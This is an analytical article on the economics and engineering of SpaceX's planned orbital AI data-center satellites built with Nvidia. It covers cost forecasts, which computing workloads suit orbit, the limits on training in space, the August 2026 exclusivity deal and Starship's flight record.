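BCG, another consultancy, estimates that computing in orbit would cost $660–750 million per megawatt over 20 years, compared with $230–300 million on the ground. GPUs account for roughly half of the orbital cost, which is at least as much as the total cost of a ground data center. GPU spending is that high probably because BCG assumes a failure can force the operator to retire a whole satellite, including its working chips. With launch two-thirds cheaper and satellites half as heavy, BCG expects orbit to cost 1.8 times as much as the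 ground if 30% of satellites fail and 1.5 times as much if 10% do. In its most favorable case, orbit costs 10% more.

The forecasts disagree most about the cost of building satellites. In Forethought's $100 scenario, the satellite and its launch together cost less than $10,000 per kW. Nishball and colleagues put today's satellite at about $49,000 per kW before launch. They expect the premium for computing in orbit rather than on the ground to shrink to about 30% by the early 2030s and disappear by about 2040. Both forecasts assume a cheap Starship, so Starship's success would not show which is right. Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* also identifies manufacturing as the largest cost, and suggests that computing in orbit starts to make economic sense if powerful satellites cost about half as much as today's Starlinks.

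### Why cheap power saves so little

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, although the case for orbit starts from free solar power. On Nishball and colleagues' assumptions, electricity accounts for about 18 cents of the $2.37 hourly cost of a B300 on the ground, or less than 8%.

Orbit also avoids the cost of the building and the technicians, which together with electricity make up 57 cents, or 24%, of the ground cost. A satellite that cost nothing to build, launch and operate would therefore make computing 24% cheaper. Forethought's best case for orbit, with launch at $50 per kg, saves 18–19%. For space to be "by far" the cheapest place for AI, as Musk predicts, either facilities on the ground would have to be much more expensive or chips much cheaper.

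Chip prices seem to be moving the other way. Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), a podcast summary from July, puts the cost before computing hardware at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. It adds that Nvidia's guidance for its next large systems points toward $100 per watt. At that hardware price, the total would be $175 per watt in orbit and $117 on the ground, a 50% premium for orbit. With hardware at $32 per watt, the figure from Nishball and colleagues, the premium would be almost 120%.

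Expensive chips thus reduce orbit's extra cost in percentage terms, but the difference remains $58 per watt. They also make losing a satellite more expensive. A 5% insurance premium on chips worth $100,000 per kW would be $5,000 per kW, more than the $4,100 that orbit saves on five years of electricity. Without insurance, SpaceX would bear the losses itself.

### The case for orbit

Musk argues that solar panels produce far more energy in orbit. By Forethought's figures, this makes solar power cheaper in orbit than on the ground only if launch costs less than $250 per kg. A Starlink-type array that supplies 1 kW continuously costs about $1,200 to make and weighs 17.6 kg. On the ground, solar panels with batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather cost about $5,600. At today's launch price of $1,500 per kg, the space array costs about $27,500 including launch, nearly five times as much as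 the ground system. At $100 per kg it costs about $3,000, so Musk's argument is sound if Starship succeeds, but the saving of $2,600 per kW is only a tenth of the price of the servers.

Mass production could make a larger difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production for more than 40 years. If satellites got cheaper at the same rate, ten doublings would reduce the satellite's cost from $49,000 to about $5,300 per kW. Whether this is realistic depends on whether AI1 counts as a new product. Ten doublings would take about 1,000 satellites if it does, but 10 million if it continues the production of Starlinks, of which there are already about 10,000. The real number is probably in between, since SpaceX is familiar with the solar panels but the large liquid radiator is new.

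SpaceX would also avoid the profit margins that companies without their own rockets pay on launches. Six Colors quoted Andrew McCalip, the engineer who called the economics close, as saying that owning both SpaceX and xAI was "not a terrible place to be". This advantage is smaller when rockets are scarce, because SpaceX can't sell the flights it uses itself.

The argument that orbit avoids the wait for a grid connection is stronger. Connecting a large site takes five years in many parts of the US, according to Forethought, and about seven in northern Virginia, according to Nishball and colleagues. Nishball and colleagues estimate that starting a 200-megawatt data center six months early is worth $400–500 million, or $4,000–5,000 per kW for each year saved. At 2026 prices, orbit costs about $90,000 per kW more up front, so it would have to save around 20 years of waiting to break even. In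 Forethought's $250 scenario, the extra cost over a grid-connected site is $10,600 per kW, which saving two and a half years would pay for.

But a company can avoid the grid queue by generating its own power, as SpaceX did in Memphis. Forethought's solar and gas site does this at slightly less than the cost of a grid connection. Nishball and colleagues put data centers with their own generation at $15,000–20,000 per kW, compared with $12,000–15,000 on the grid, and expect them to provide half of the new power for AI by 2028. Launches to orbit are limited too. Forethought notes that federal site approvals limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for about one gigawatt a year at 100 tons per flight and AI1's 70 kW per ton.

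### One satellite and a constellation

SpaceX can easily afford a demonstration. The total would be about $145 million even if it flew AI1 alone on a Falcon 9 at the list price of $74 million, paid $100,000 per kW for a 120 kW computer, and spent ten times Nishball and colleagues' $49,000 per kW on the satellite. That is a little over 1% of what SpaceX's AI business invested in 2025, and less than four days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX. The total excludes the design work and the factory, which SpaceX would have to pay for anyway if it wanted a constellation.

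The satellite wouldn't earn this back. At the roughly $5 per GPU per hour that Anthropic pays, 72 GPUs running continuously for five years would bring in about $16 million. The satellite is a test, so it doesn't have to be profitable, but SpaceX would learn little from launching it about whether a constellation could be. It would learn more from the cost of building the second hundred satellites.

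A constellation would cost far more. In Forethought's $100 scenario, one gigawatt costs $35 billion, more than the $20.7 billion SpaceX spent on capital investment across all its businesses in 2025. The 10 gigawatts a year that SpaceX considers commercially attractive would cost $350 billion annually, including $256 billion for computing hardware that costs the same on the ground. New Space Economy reported that Huang, whose company would sell much of that hardware, told investors that the economics of AI in space were poor today but would improve.

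A constellation could make money before computing in orbit became as cheap as computing on the ground. If customers keep paying $5 an hour for a GPU, SpaceX needs to cut its orbital cost from almost $11 an hour to below $5 to make a profit, and to about $2.50 to match the ground. Nishball and colleagues forecast that computing in orbit will cost 30% more than on the ground in the early 2030s, which would be low enough to make a profit if ground costs and rents stayed where they are.

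Even then, SpaceX would earn more from the same GPU on the ground, so it would send chips to orbit only if it had no room for them in data centers. Nishball and colleagues instead expect enough data centers but too few chips for the next few years. They predict that AI will take about 86% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer factories in 2027, and that new factories may not ease the shortage much until 2032 to 2034.

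## Which computing work suits a satellite

A GPU in orbit costs more than the same GPU on the ground, so it should do work that benefits from being in orbit, or at least loses little. The two candidates are processing data gathered in space and answering requests from Earth, mostly to language models. In August 2026, Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* put processing space data first, describing a satellite that would analyze photographs and sensor readings on board and send down only the answer.

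### One image, from sensor to user

The European Space Agency (ESA) has a small satellite called Φsat-2 that runs AI on board. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes its images as 4,096 pixels on a side, with eight color bands and 12 bits per band, so each image is 1.6 billion bits, or about 200 MB. Sending one takes 32 seconds at 50 megabits per second, the downlink rate that Singh (2026) used for a similar calculation in *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?*. Larger satellites can have faster downlinks. eoPortal lists 560 megabits per second for Europe's Sentinel-2, which could send the same image in about three seconds.

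If all the processing happens on the ground, the satellite stores the image until it passes a ground station. According to *Trabant* (2025), operators usually put these stations near the poles so that a satellite in a polar orbit passes one each time it circles the Earth, about every 95 minutes. A pass lasts up to about ten minutes, long enough to send 18 images at 50 megabits per second. The station forwards the image to a data center, where software corrects the brightness, works out the location each pixel shows, and searches for what the user wants to find, such as an algal bloom.

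A chip on the satellite can instead make the same corrections and run the search before the satellite comes within range of the ground station. If the result is a map with one byte for each patch of 32 by 32 pixels, it takes up 16 kB, about 1/12,000 the size of the image, and the satellite can send it in three milliseconds.

Sending a map instead of a single image saves only half a minute of transmission and some work on the ground, and the satellite may still have to wait up to an hour and a half to reach a ground station. The saving grows when a satellite collects more images than it can send in one pass. A satellite that collects 100 images between passes would need five or six passes to send them all, but could send 100 maps in a quarter of a second. It can also send a small map through a relay satellite without waiting for a ground station.

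Singh tested the data reduction on the ground with Sentinel-2 images of Seattle and Bengaluru. Replacing the images with outlines of their clouds cut the data by 99.7% to 99.99%. The cloud maps came with the images, so the test measured only how much smaller the outlines were and did not show how well a satellite could detect the clouds. Nobody can reconstruct the images from the outlines if a different question comes up later.

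Speed matters most in emergencies. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares existing European services with a planned Italian one that maps burnt land partly on its satellites. The Europe-wide fire service takes days to deliver its first information, and the emergency mapping service takes hours. The Italian service's target is minutes to hours, but its burnt-area model was still being integrated.

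### Φsat-2 as a working case

ESA launched the Φsat-2 satellite on August 16, 2024. ESA's *Facts and figures* lists it at 9 kg and 22 × 10 × 33 cm. Its six AI applications detect clouds, ships, wildfires and unusual patches of sea, turn images into street maps, and compress images. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) puts the budget at about €3 million, including the launch and a year of operations. The satellite takes about 12 images a day. In March 2026, ESA planned to extend the mission by a year because it was working well.

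Szywala and colleagues built the application that looks for unusual patches of sea. It cuts an image into patches and discards the land. A neural network with about a million parameters then reduces each sea patch to 16 numbers, which a statistical model of normal sea uses to score how unusual the patch is. The last stage labels the unusual patches as oil, algae or sediment. The team estimated that processing an image would take about five minutes on hardware like the satellite's.

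The software ran in orbit as intended, but its first results were poor. The team had trained it before launch on simulated images, and on real ones it mistook large areas of ordinary sea for anomalies, mostly sediment. The team retrained every stage on 16 real images. On eight others, each stage scored above 94% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. This was a small test on the ground, and as of October 2026 the team had not uploaded the new version.

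The episode is a good argument against sending down only results, because the team needed real images on the ground to fix the software. ESA first planned to transmit only the results of the AI applications, but its *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* explains that the agency decided during commissioning to give users the images too. The 12 images a day total only 2.4 GB, which the satellite can send down in one good pass.

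### A formula for choosing where to compute

Thummala and Falco (2026), in *When to compute in space*, propose a method for choosing among four places: a satellite's own flight computer, an orbital data center, a computer at the ground station, and a data center on Earth. The method first rules out any place that breaks a hard limit on delay, reliability, quality, cost or law. It then gives each remaining place a score from 0 to 1 on criteria such as delay, energy per task, spare power and cooling, time in contact with the ground, data reduction, cost and staff time. The total is a weighted average with a deduction for missing information:

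total = Σ(w × s) / Σw − λ × (1 − φ)

Here s is the score on one criterion and w is its weight. Both sums run over the criteria with known values, φ is those criteria's share of the total weight, and λ sets how large the penalty for missing values is.

The first example is software that watches a spacecraft for signs of hacking and has to react within 250 milliseconds. Both options on the ground are too slow. The orbital data center scores 0.745 and the flight computer 0.742, but this lead looks like an arithmetic error. Before the formula's deduction, the flight computer led by 0.806 to 0.801. The deduction should be the same for both because they have values for the same eight criteria, so the flight computer should still be ahead. With a gap this small, a slight change in the weights could also reverse the order.

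In the second example, training an AI model, a data center on the ground scores 0.784, a group of satellites 0.675, and a split between the two 0.352. Thummala and Falco made up the inputs for illustration and assumed a generously low cost for orbit, $10 per unit of training against $12 on the ground. Shorter delays and better reliability helped the ground data center score highest despite its higher cost.

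The method is more useful for exposing assumptions than for settling the choice. Thummala and Falco acknowledge that some considerations override any score. For example, a mission can't process secret data where it can't safely manage the encryption keys.

### How the data would reach Starmind

SpaceX's published design for AI1 has no camera, so another satellite would have to supply the images. That satellite would need a laser link. If it had only a radio link to the ground, it would have to send its images to Earth first, and there would be no point in sending them back up.

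Laser terminals are only starting to appear on such satellites. *Capella Validates Mynaric Optical Terminal on Latest SAR Satellite* (Jewett, 2026) reported in June that the radar-imaging company Capella had put one on a satellite for the first time. The satellite builder Muon Space plans to launch its first satellite with one of SpaceX's "mini laser" terminals in the first quarter of 2027. These terminals carry 25 gigabits per second over up to 4,000 km (Via Satellite, 2025). At that rate, the 200 MB image would reach Starlink or AI1 in less than a tenth of a second.

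But the same link removes much of the reason to process the image in orbit, because Starlink can carry the image to the ground as well as to AI1. According to Tom's Hardware's *Starlink and Muon fuse space lasers and satellites*, Muon expects the link to cut the delay in delivering data from an average of 20 minutes to almost nothing, which involves no computing in orbit.

Computing in orbit would still help if the links to the ground filled up. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) proposes orbital data centers that serve many client satellites, partly because it predicts such congestion. *BIER-DC* (2026) notes that some observation missions can produce terabytes a day. One terabyte a day averages only 93 megabits per second, about the speed of a household broadband connection. It would take a great many such satellites to congest a network built to carry internet traffic for millions of people.

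### Whether today's data need 72 GPUs

The American-Indian radar satellite NISAR is a demanding test case because its radars produce more data per day than any earlier Earth mission of either country's space agency. NASA JPL's *Mission Overview* gives a figure of about 40 terabits (5 TB) of raw data a day. According to NASA JPL's *Spacecraft and Ground System*, the American data go from an onboard recorder by radio to one of four ground stations in Norway, Chile, Alaska and Virginia, then to cloud computers and a public archive.

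NISAR's 5 TB a day averages 58 MB per second. Φsat-2's chip processes about 0.7 MB per second when it searches for unusual patches of sea, so about 80 such chips could keep up with NISAR if the work per byte were the same. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) gives a power draw of 1.8 watts for a cloud detector on the same type of chip. At that rate, 80 chips would draw roughly 150 watts, about a thousandth of the power of an NVL72. Radar data need more preparation than photographs, so the real figure would be higher, but it could rise many times over and still be below an NVL72's.

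The rack would have spare capacity even with a much larger model. If a model used 100 billion parameters per token and read each 16-by-16-pixel square as one token, a Φsat-2 image would take about 13 million billion operations. At 30% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the rack could process six or seven images a second, or about 115 TB a day, which is more than 20 times NISAR's raw output.

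Nvidia offers products at both scales, with small Jetson modules for processing on board observation satellites and Kyber Galaxy for "data center-class inference in space".

Processing doesn't always shrink the data. NISAR's finished products come to about 80 TB a day, according to NASA JPL, or 16 times the raw data. Making all of them in orbit would create a downlink problem that doesn't exist now.

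### Answering requests from Earth

Text suits a satellite much better, because a language model does a lot of computing for every bit it sends. One token is about four characters, or 32 bits. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token performs about two operations for each parameter, or 100 billion per token. That is about three billion operations per bit.

The link can therefore be small. Rubin chips with 45 °C coolant use an estimated 0.213 joules per token, so 120 kW produces about 560,000 tokens per second. As plain text, that is 18 megabits per second, about the same as one 4K video stream. Sending each token in its own packet with 100 bytes of addressing would still take less than half a gigabit per second. SpaceX plans links of about a terabit per second for AI1. Prompts can be much longer than answers, especially when a coding agent reads a large program, but even ten times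 as much text would fit easily.

Singh rates language models lower than this suggests. Running them in batches averages 3.2 across five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, compared with 4.2 for preparing satellite images and 4.4 for analyzing radio signals picked up in space. Language models lose points partly because they don't shrink their input much. This is a poor test for text, which is already small, though it is sensible for images.

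The delay depends on where the user is. A dawn-dusk orbit stays above places where the Sun is rising or setting, but many users are awake in the middle of the day, when they can be up to a quarter of the way around the globe from the orbit. Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, calculated round-trip times to satellites at 650 km through a network like Starlink. A user directly below the orbit waits 5.4 milliseconds, and a user 10,000 km to the side waits about 80. These figures exclude delays from queues and detours. For comparison, Singh gives 20–30 milliseconds for a round trip across the United States by fiber and 120–180 between continents.

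The first AI1 will be alone, so it will sometimes be on the far side of the Earth from the user. A signal would then take about 150 milliseconds to get there and back through Starlink. People chatting with a model would hardly notice the delay, because it comes once per answer and the tokens then arrive at their normal pace. The delay matters more for agents, because one that makes 100 calls in a row to software on Earth, at 80 milliseconds each, would spend eight seconds waiting. Running that software on the satellite's CPUs would avoid most of that wait.

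### Why training a large model is harder

Training spreads one job over thousands of GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, each rack holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, every rack calculates a small correction for every parameter, and the racks must average these corrections before any of them can continue. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 2 TB. A laser link of 100 gigabits per second needs 160 seconds to send that. A ground rack with 72 network links of 100 gigabytes per second each could send it in about 0.3 seconds.

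*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, by Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology, works out what this means for a data center of about one gigawatt. It compares 8,000 racks in a building with 8,000 satellites, each treated as one rack. On the ground, layers of switches give every rack many parallel paths to every other. In orbit, each satellite connects by laser only to its neighbors, four in a flat grid or six in a cube. The satellites fly a few hundred meters apart, and each link carries 100 gigabits per second, as on today's Starlinks.

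The crucial measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can cross from one half of the network to the other.

| | Racks on the ground | Satellites in a flat grid | Satellites in a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one link | 100 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

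The fastest speed the network allows is its bisection bandwidth times the number of operations performed for each byte that crosses the middle. Van Berkel estimates about six operations per parameter for each token and 12 bytes of traffic per parameter for each step. With a million tokens in a step, the racks perform 500,000 operations per byte. The cube can then reach 5 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) and the flat grid about 1.1. The building reaches about 2,000, and its chips set that limit. Training in orbit would therefore be 400 to 1,800 times slower. A run that takes four months on the ground would take more than 130 years in the cube.

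Inference has no such penalty if each satellite answers its own requests, because the satellites don't have to exchange data. Van Berkel considers this approach promising.

The training penalty depends heavily on the speed of the links. AI1's planned links are ten times as fast as the ones van Berkel assumed, and Google's Suncatcher team envisions links ten times as fast as AI1's. The table applies van Berkel's formula to all three speeds.

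| Speed of each link | Slowdown in a flat grid | Slowdown in a cube |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 1,800 times | 400 times |
| 1 terabit per second | 180 times | 40 times |
| 10 terabits per second | 18 times | 4 times |

The assumption of a million tokens per step probably exaggerates the problem. Dividing a million tokens among 8,000 racks gives each rack only 125 to process before it has to exchange corrections. Meta used up to 16 million tokens per step for its largest Llama 3 model. With steps of that size, every slowdown in the table would be 16 times smaller, as long as the network remained the bottleneck. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to averaging after every step, but Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets groups of GPUs train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. It is less clear how well this works for the largest models.

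Training in orbit would be harder than the formula suggests. The usual averaging methods send data across the middle of such a grid more than once. The satellites would need 32,000 to 48,000 precisely aimed laser beams and would have to stay out of one another's shadows. Failures would also be frequent. If each rack had an uncorrectable memory error every 36 hours, the trial figure derived from Google's proton tests, one of the 8,000 racks would have an error about every 16 seconds. At the failure rate Meta reported, the same number of GPUs on the ground would be interrupted about every five minutes.

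Van Berkel set out to estimate how the gap would change over five years, but the paper discusses possible remedies without giving yearly figures. Faster lasers would help most. Extra satellites used only as switches could imitate the network in a building. Putting eight racks on each satellite would hurt, because a cube of 1,000 large satellites has only a quarter as many links across its middle, though SpaceX could offset this by fitting more lasers to each one. Van Berkel concludes that cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit within two to three years is "not credible" and that even ten years looks "optimistic". The two-to-three-year verdict seems safe, but the ten-year one is less certain because the result depends heavily on link speed and training method.

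### What fits inside one satellite

One AI1 could run very large models without links to other computing satellites. Storing a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter leaves about 20 TB of the rack's memory for conversations. Each conversation needs a KV cache, which stores data computed from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them for each new word. Troch and colleagues cite a 12.6 GB cache for a prompt of about 32,000 tokens on Qwen3-235B, an open model. If the trillion-parameter model needed the same amount, the satellite could hold about 1,600 such conversations at once.

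Two satellites can share inference if one processes the prompt and sends the intermediate results to the other, which generates the answer. Troch and colleagues found that at 800 gigabits per second, this transfer accounts for 4–6% of the wait for the first token, and that a distance of 1,000 km adds 3.3 milliseconds. Splitting each layer of the model between two satellites is much harder, because they have to exchange data at every layer for every token. With 94 layers and satellites 100 km apart, signal travel alone takes 63 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 16 tokens per second. To reach 100 tokens per second, the satellites would have to be within about 1 to 3 km of each other.

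One satellite could also do some training. At 40% of the rack's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about six days. Fine-tuning a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on a billion tokens of new text would take about an hour and a half. But training that larger model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens would take about five years, which is as long as the satellite is likely to last.

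## August 2026: the exclusive Nvidia agreement and the 2027 date

In July, Musk raised AI1's planned power so that the satellite could carry a full Rubin rack. SpaceX and Nvidia confirmed in August that they were building it together. Musk gave the first details on August 4, in SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company (SpaceX, 2026). He told investors that SpaceX had decided to "build exclusively on Nvidia" because it considered Vera Rubin the best architecture for AI. He said the Starmind satellite would essentially be an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72, and that he expected to start launching such satellites "next year". *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reproduces an X post from the same day in which SpaceX wrote that it was designing AI1's computer with Nvidia.

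Musk also said SpaceX would use the new design on the ground, because it was much simpler than the normal rack and would cost less. SpaceX could then run the machine in a data center for months before launch and find many of its faults. But AI1's computer would be a new machine, so data centers' experience with the standard rack would only partly apply.

Nvidia made its own announcement on August 24. Most of it was about the Vera CPU, which SpaceXAI will use on the ground for AI agents. Nvidia says Vera finishes such tasks up to 1.8 times as fast as x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. The announcement also described the satellite but gave no launch date. Musk said on X that day that the launch would be in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028".

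### How much of this is a commitment

"Exclusive" describes a decision by SpaceX, and neither company has published a contract. On the call, Musk gave no duration, minimum order or penalty for buying elsewhere, and Nvidia did not mention exclusivity in its August 24 release. The arrangement seems to restrict only SpaceX, since Nvidia still sells GPUs to SpaceX's competitors on the ground and works with Starcloud and others in orbit.

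Nvidia used firmer language about the hardware on Earth than about the satellite. It wrote that SpaceXAI "will deploy" Vera CPUs, without giving a quantity, and "plans to expand" its Vera Rubin clusters. It called the satellite "planned" and wrote that the companies were still "working to adapt" the rack to orbit. Musk wrote on the same day that they had already "designed" it. Both statements can be true, because engineers still have to build, test and usually change a finished design, but Nvidia's phrase suggests less progress than Musk's.

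In the legal text at the end of the release, Nvidia describes its expectations about SpaceX's plans as forward-looking statements, offers many of the products on a "when-and-if-available basis", and tells readers not to take the statements as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation". SpaceX and Nvidia could therefore postpone or cancel the launch without breaking any public promise. Most large technology companies print similar text, so it is not a sign that Nvidia doubts the project.

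### What each company gains

The agreement is worth far more to both companies on the ground than in orbit. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing at the end of June and expected more than two by the end of 2026. Musk said the total at the end of 2027 would be closer to 10 gigawatts than to five, so more than 7.5. Growing from two gigawatts to 7.5 in a year would take about 2.2 million Rubin GPUs, based on the 2.5 kW per GPU in Nvidia's model data center. The first AI1 would carry 72 GPUs, about one in 30,000 of that total.

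The main benefit for SpaceX is probably supply. Musk said his understanding with Nvidia was that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percentage" of its GPUs in 2027. SpaceX can rent out whatever it doesn't need. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year, and that SpaceX had signed another $6.7 billion of rental contracts in the first weeks of the third quarter. Google is one of the customers, with 110,000 GPUs, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceX's Q2 takeaways*. SpaceX also gets software that its staff already use and help from the engineers who designed the rack.

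Nvidia gains a very large customer that has agreed not to buy from its rivals. The agreement may also delay a new competitor, since SpaceX had been planning to make its own chips for orbit through Terafab. Analysts at the investment research firm Morningstar wrote in *SpaceX Earnings* that they weren't sure whether the agreement was a retreat from that plan. The reason could just be timing, since a new chip factory takes years to build and Terafab was never likely to supply a satellite in 2027. Musk also did not say how long SpaceX would stay exclusive.

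Investors paid more attention to the spending. Leong reported that SpaceX made $18.4 billion in capital investments in the second quarter, including $15.8 billion for AI infrastructure, and that its shares fell nearly 10% before the market opened the next day.

### Nvidia's shares in SpaceX

Nvidia is also a shareholder in SpaceX. US law requires large investors to report their holdings of listed shares each quarter on Form 13F. Nvidia's form for June 30 put its SpaceX shares at about $21 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026). Its next form, filed on November 16, lists 130.5 million shares at the end of September, 7.7 million more than in June (EconoTimes, *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares*, 2026). A 13F lists holdings, not transactions, so it doesn't explain the increase. Nvidia sold a quarter of its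 Intel shares over the same period, which made SpaceX its largest disclosed holding (Beren, *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia’s Largest Holding*, 2026).

Nvidia's stake in SpaceX came from SpaceX's merger with xAI in February, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)’s Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Stake Traces Back* (2026). Nvidia had invested in xAI, one of its customers, and the merger turned that investment into SpaceX shares. Even at the $1.25 trillion valuation from February, the $21 billion stake would be less than 2% of the company, too little to give Nvidia control.

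Critics of such investments worry about circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the purchase as revenue. Demand then looks stronger than it would without the supplier's money. This concern fits xAI in 2025, when it was losing billions of dollars a year, better than SpaceX in August 2026. SpaceX did not need Nvidia's money to buy Nvidia's chips, because it had raised $85.7 billion from its stock market listing and $25 billion from bonds, and it held $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

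If the companies that rent GPUs from SpaceX cut their spending, SpaceX would order fewer chips and its shares would probably fall, so Nvidia would lose sales and part of its investment at the same time. Nvidia also has a financial interest in good news about Starmind, because each $1 rise in SpaceX's share price adds about $130 million to Nvidia's stake. Its support for the satellite is therefore not an independent judgment that the plan will work, although Nvidia would want to promote its own product even if it owned no shares.

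### From 2028 to 2027

In its May prospectus, SpaceX said it expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". Musk moved the date up to 2027 on August 4, when he told investors to expect launches "next year". OODA Loop described his August 24 post as moving the launch up, but that post only narrowed the date to the final quarter of 2027.

A launch in the last quarter of 2027 would come at most three months before the start of 2028, although Ehsan wrote that the two schedules differ by at least a year. The dates may also refer to different stages of the project. SpaceX could launch one test satellite in late 2027 and begin regular deployment in 2028, which would fit both the prospectus and Musk's "significant scale in 2028".

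SpaceX did not explain the change on the call, and no analyst asked about it. One possible reason is that Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin in 2026, so SpaceX no longer had to wait for a chip of its own.

Securities law may be another reason. A US rule known as the safe harbor protects companies from many shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they label the forecasts and add warnings. Nvidia invoked it in its August release. The rule can also cover earnings calls, but not initial public offerings, so SpaceX had a good reason to choose a cautious date in May and less reason to do so in August. If that explains the change, the engineering schedule may not have sped up.

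### The computer, the satellite and the factory

From August 24, 2026, SpaceX and Nvidia had 13 to 16 months to meet the 2027 date. They need a computer that can survive launch and work in a vacuum, a satellite to power and cool it, a rocket, and a license.

To qualify a computer for flight, engineers shake it as hard as the rocket will, run it in a vacuum chamber while they heat and cool it, and expose its parts to radiation. Shaking may cause the most trouble for a rack of 72 GPUs, because the GPUs depend on thousands of fast electrical connections and on dozens of coolant joints that could leak. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia published any test results in August.

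The rest of the satellite is harder to test on the ground. Many factories have room to unfold a 70 m span of solar panels, but gravity bends panels light enough for orbit, and few vacuum chambers could hold the full-size radiator. SpaceX usually deals with this by flying early versions and accepting losses. In May 2026 it flew two modified satellites on Starship to test hardware for Starlink V3. In July it flew 20 V3 satellites, which burned up as planned after testing, and in September it launched the first ones meant for service. On the August call, SpaceX did not mention a similar test for AI1's radiator. Without one, SpaceX would have to test the radiator and the computer together on the first AI1, and a failed pump could end the mission before SpaceX learned much about how the GPUs perform in orbit.

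The Gigasat Factory in Bastrop won't help with the first satellite, because SpaceX expects it to start production in late 2027 at the earliest, and a satellite launching in the last quarter has to be finished weeks or months earlier. SpaceX would have to assemble the first AI1 by hand or on an existing line, as companies commonly do with prototypes. Adding one gigawatt in 2028 would take about 5,700 AI1 satellites, at an average of 175 kW each. SpaceX launched about 8,300 V2 Minis, its main Starlink model, between February 2023 and October 2026, or roughly 2,300 a year. In its first full year, the factory would have to build two and a half times that annual number of satellites, each with a far larger solar array and a liquid radiator.

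### Starship's record to December 2026

Starship had flown 15 times by early December 2026. The usual count is 10 successes and five failures, with the successes including test flights that were never meant to reach orbit. The last failure was in May 2025. All four flights in 2026 used the current version of the rocket and launched from the same pad in Texas.

| Flight in 2026 | Payload | Booster (first stage) | Ship (upper stage) |
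|---|---|---|---|
| 12, May 22 | 20 dummy satellites and two for testing | hit the sea at high speed | controlled splashdown |
| 13, July 24 | 20 Starlink V3 for testing | hit the sea at high speed | controlled splashdown |
| 14, September 28 | 26 Starlink V3 for service | controlled splashdown | controlled splashdown |
| 15, November 13 | 26 Starlink V3 for service | controlled splashdown after SpaceX called off a catch | landed in the tower's arms |

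Flight 14 was the first to reach orbit, even though one of the ship's engines shut down early. SpaceX cut the mission from six orbits to just under two. On Flight 15, the ship stayed up for about 22 and a half hours, restarted an engine to leave orbit, and flew back to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). The booster was supposed to return to the tower too, but it ran low on fuel and cut short the engine burn that would have brought it back, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026).

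Each of the two orbital flights carried about 44 tons, less than half of the 100 tons that SpaceX plans for this version of Starship. Each successfully released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, which weigh about 1.7 tons apiece by these figures. SpaceX's specifications for AI1 imply a similar weight of 1.7 to 2.1 tons, so Starship has already deployed satellites of roughly AI1's weight.

Reuse is less advanced. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, noted that SpaceX had not yet shown it could relaunch either stage quickly. SpaceX has reflown two boosters, both of an older version, after 131 and 221 days, and has not reflown a ship. Musk told investors in August that he considered the heat shield problem solved and saw no technical obstacle to full and rapid reuse. The November catch is good evidence that the ship can survive reentry, but SpaceX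 must inspect the ship and fly it again to learn how much repair the heat shield needs.

The next flight should launch on December 16 at the earliest, with another 26 Starlink V3 satellites. *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026) reported that SpaceX tested engines for it on December 5. In early 2027, SpaceX plans to transfer fuel between two Starships in orbit, which it needs for NASA's Moon missions but not for AI1. A Starship is also due to dock with NASA's Orion capsule around the middle of the year. These missions will compete with AI1 for flights if Starship remains scarce.

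### Whether the first satellite needs Starship

SpaceX did not name a rocket for AI1 on the August call. Starlust's *SpaceX and Nvidia join hands for the orbital launch* reported that SpaceX was relying on Starship to deliver the satellites. This is true of the constellation as a whole, but SpaceX's prospectus allowed for launching early satellites without a fully reusable Starship.

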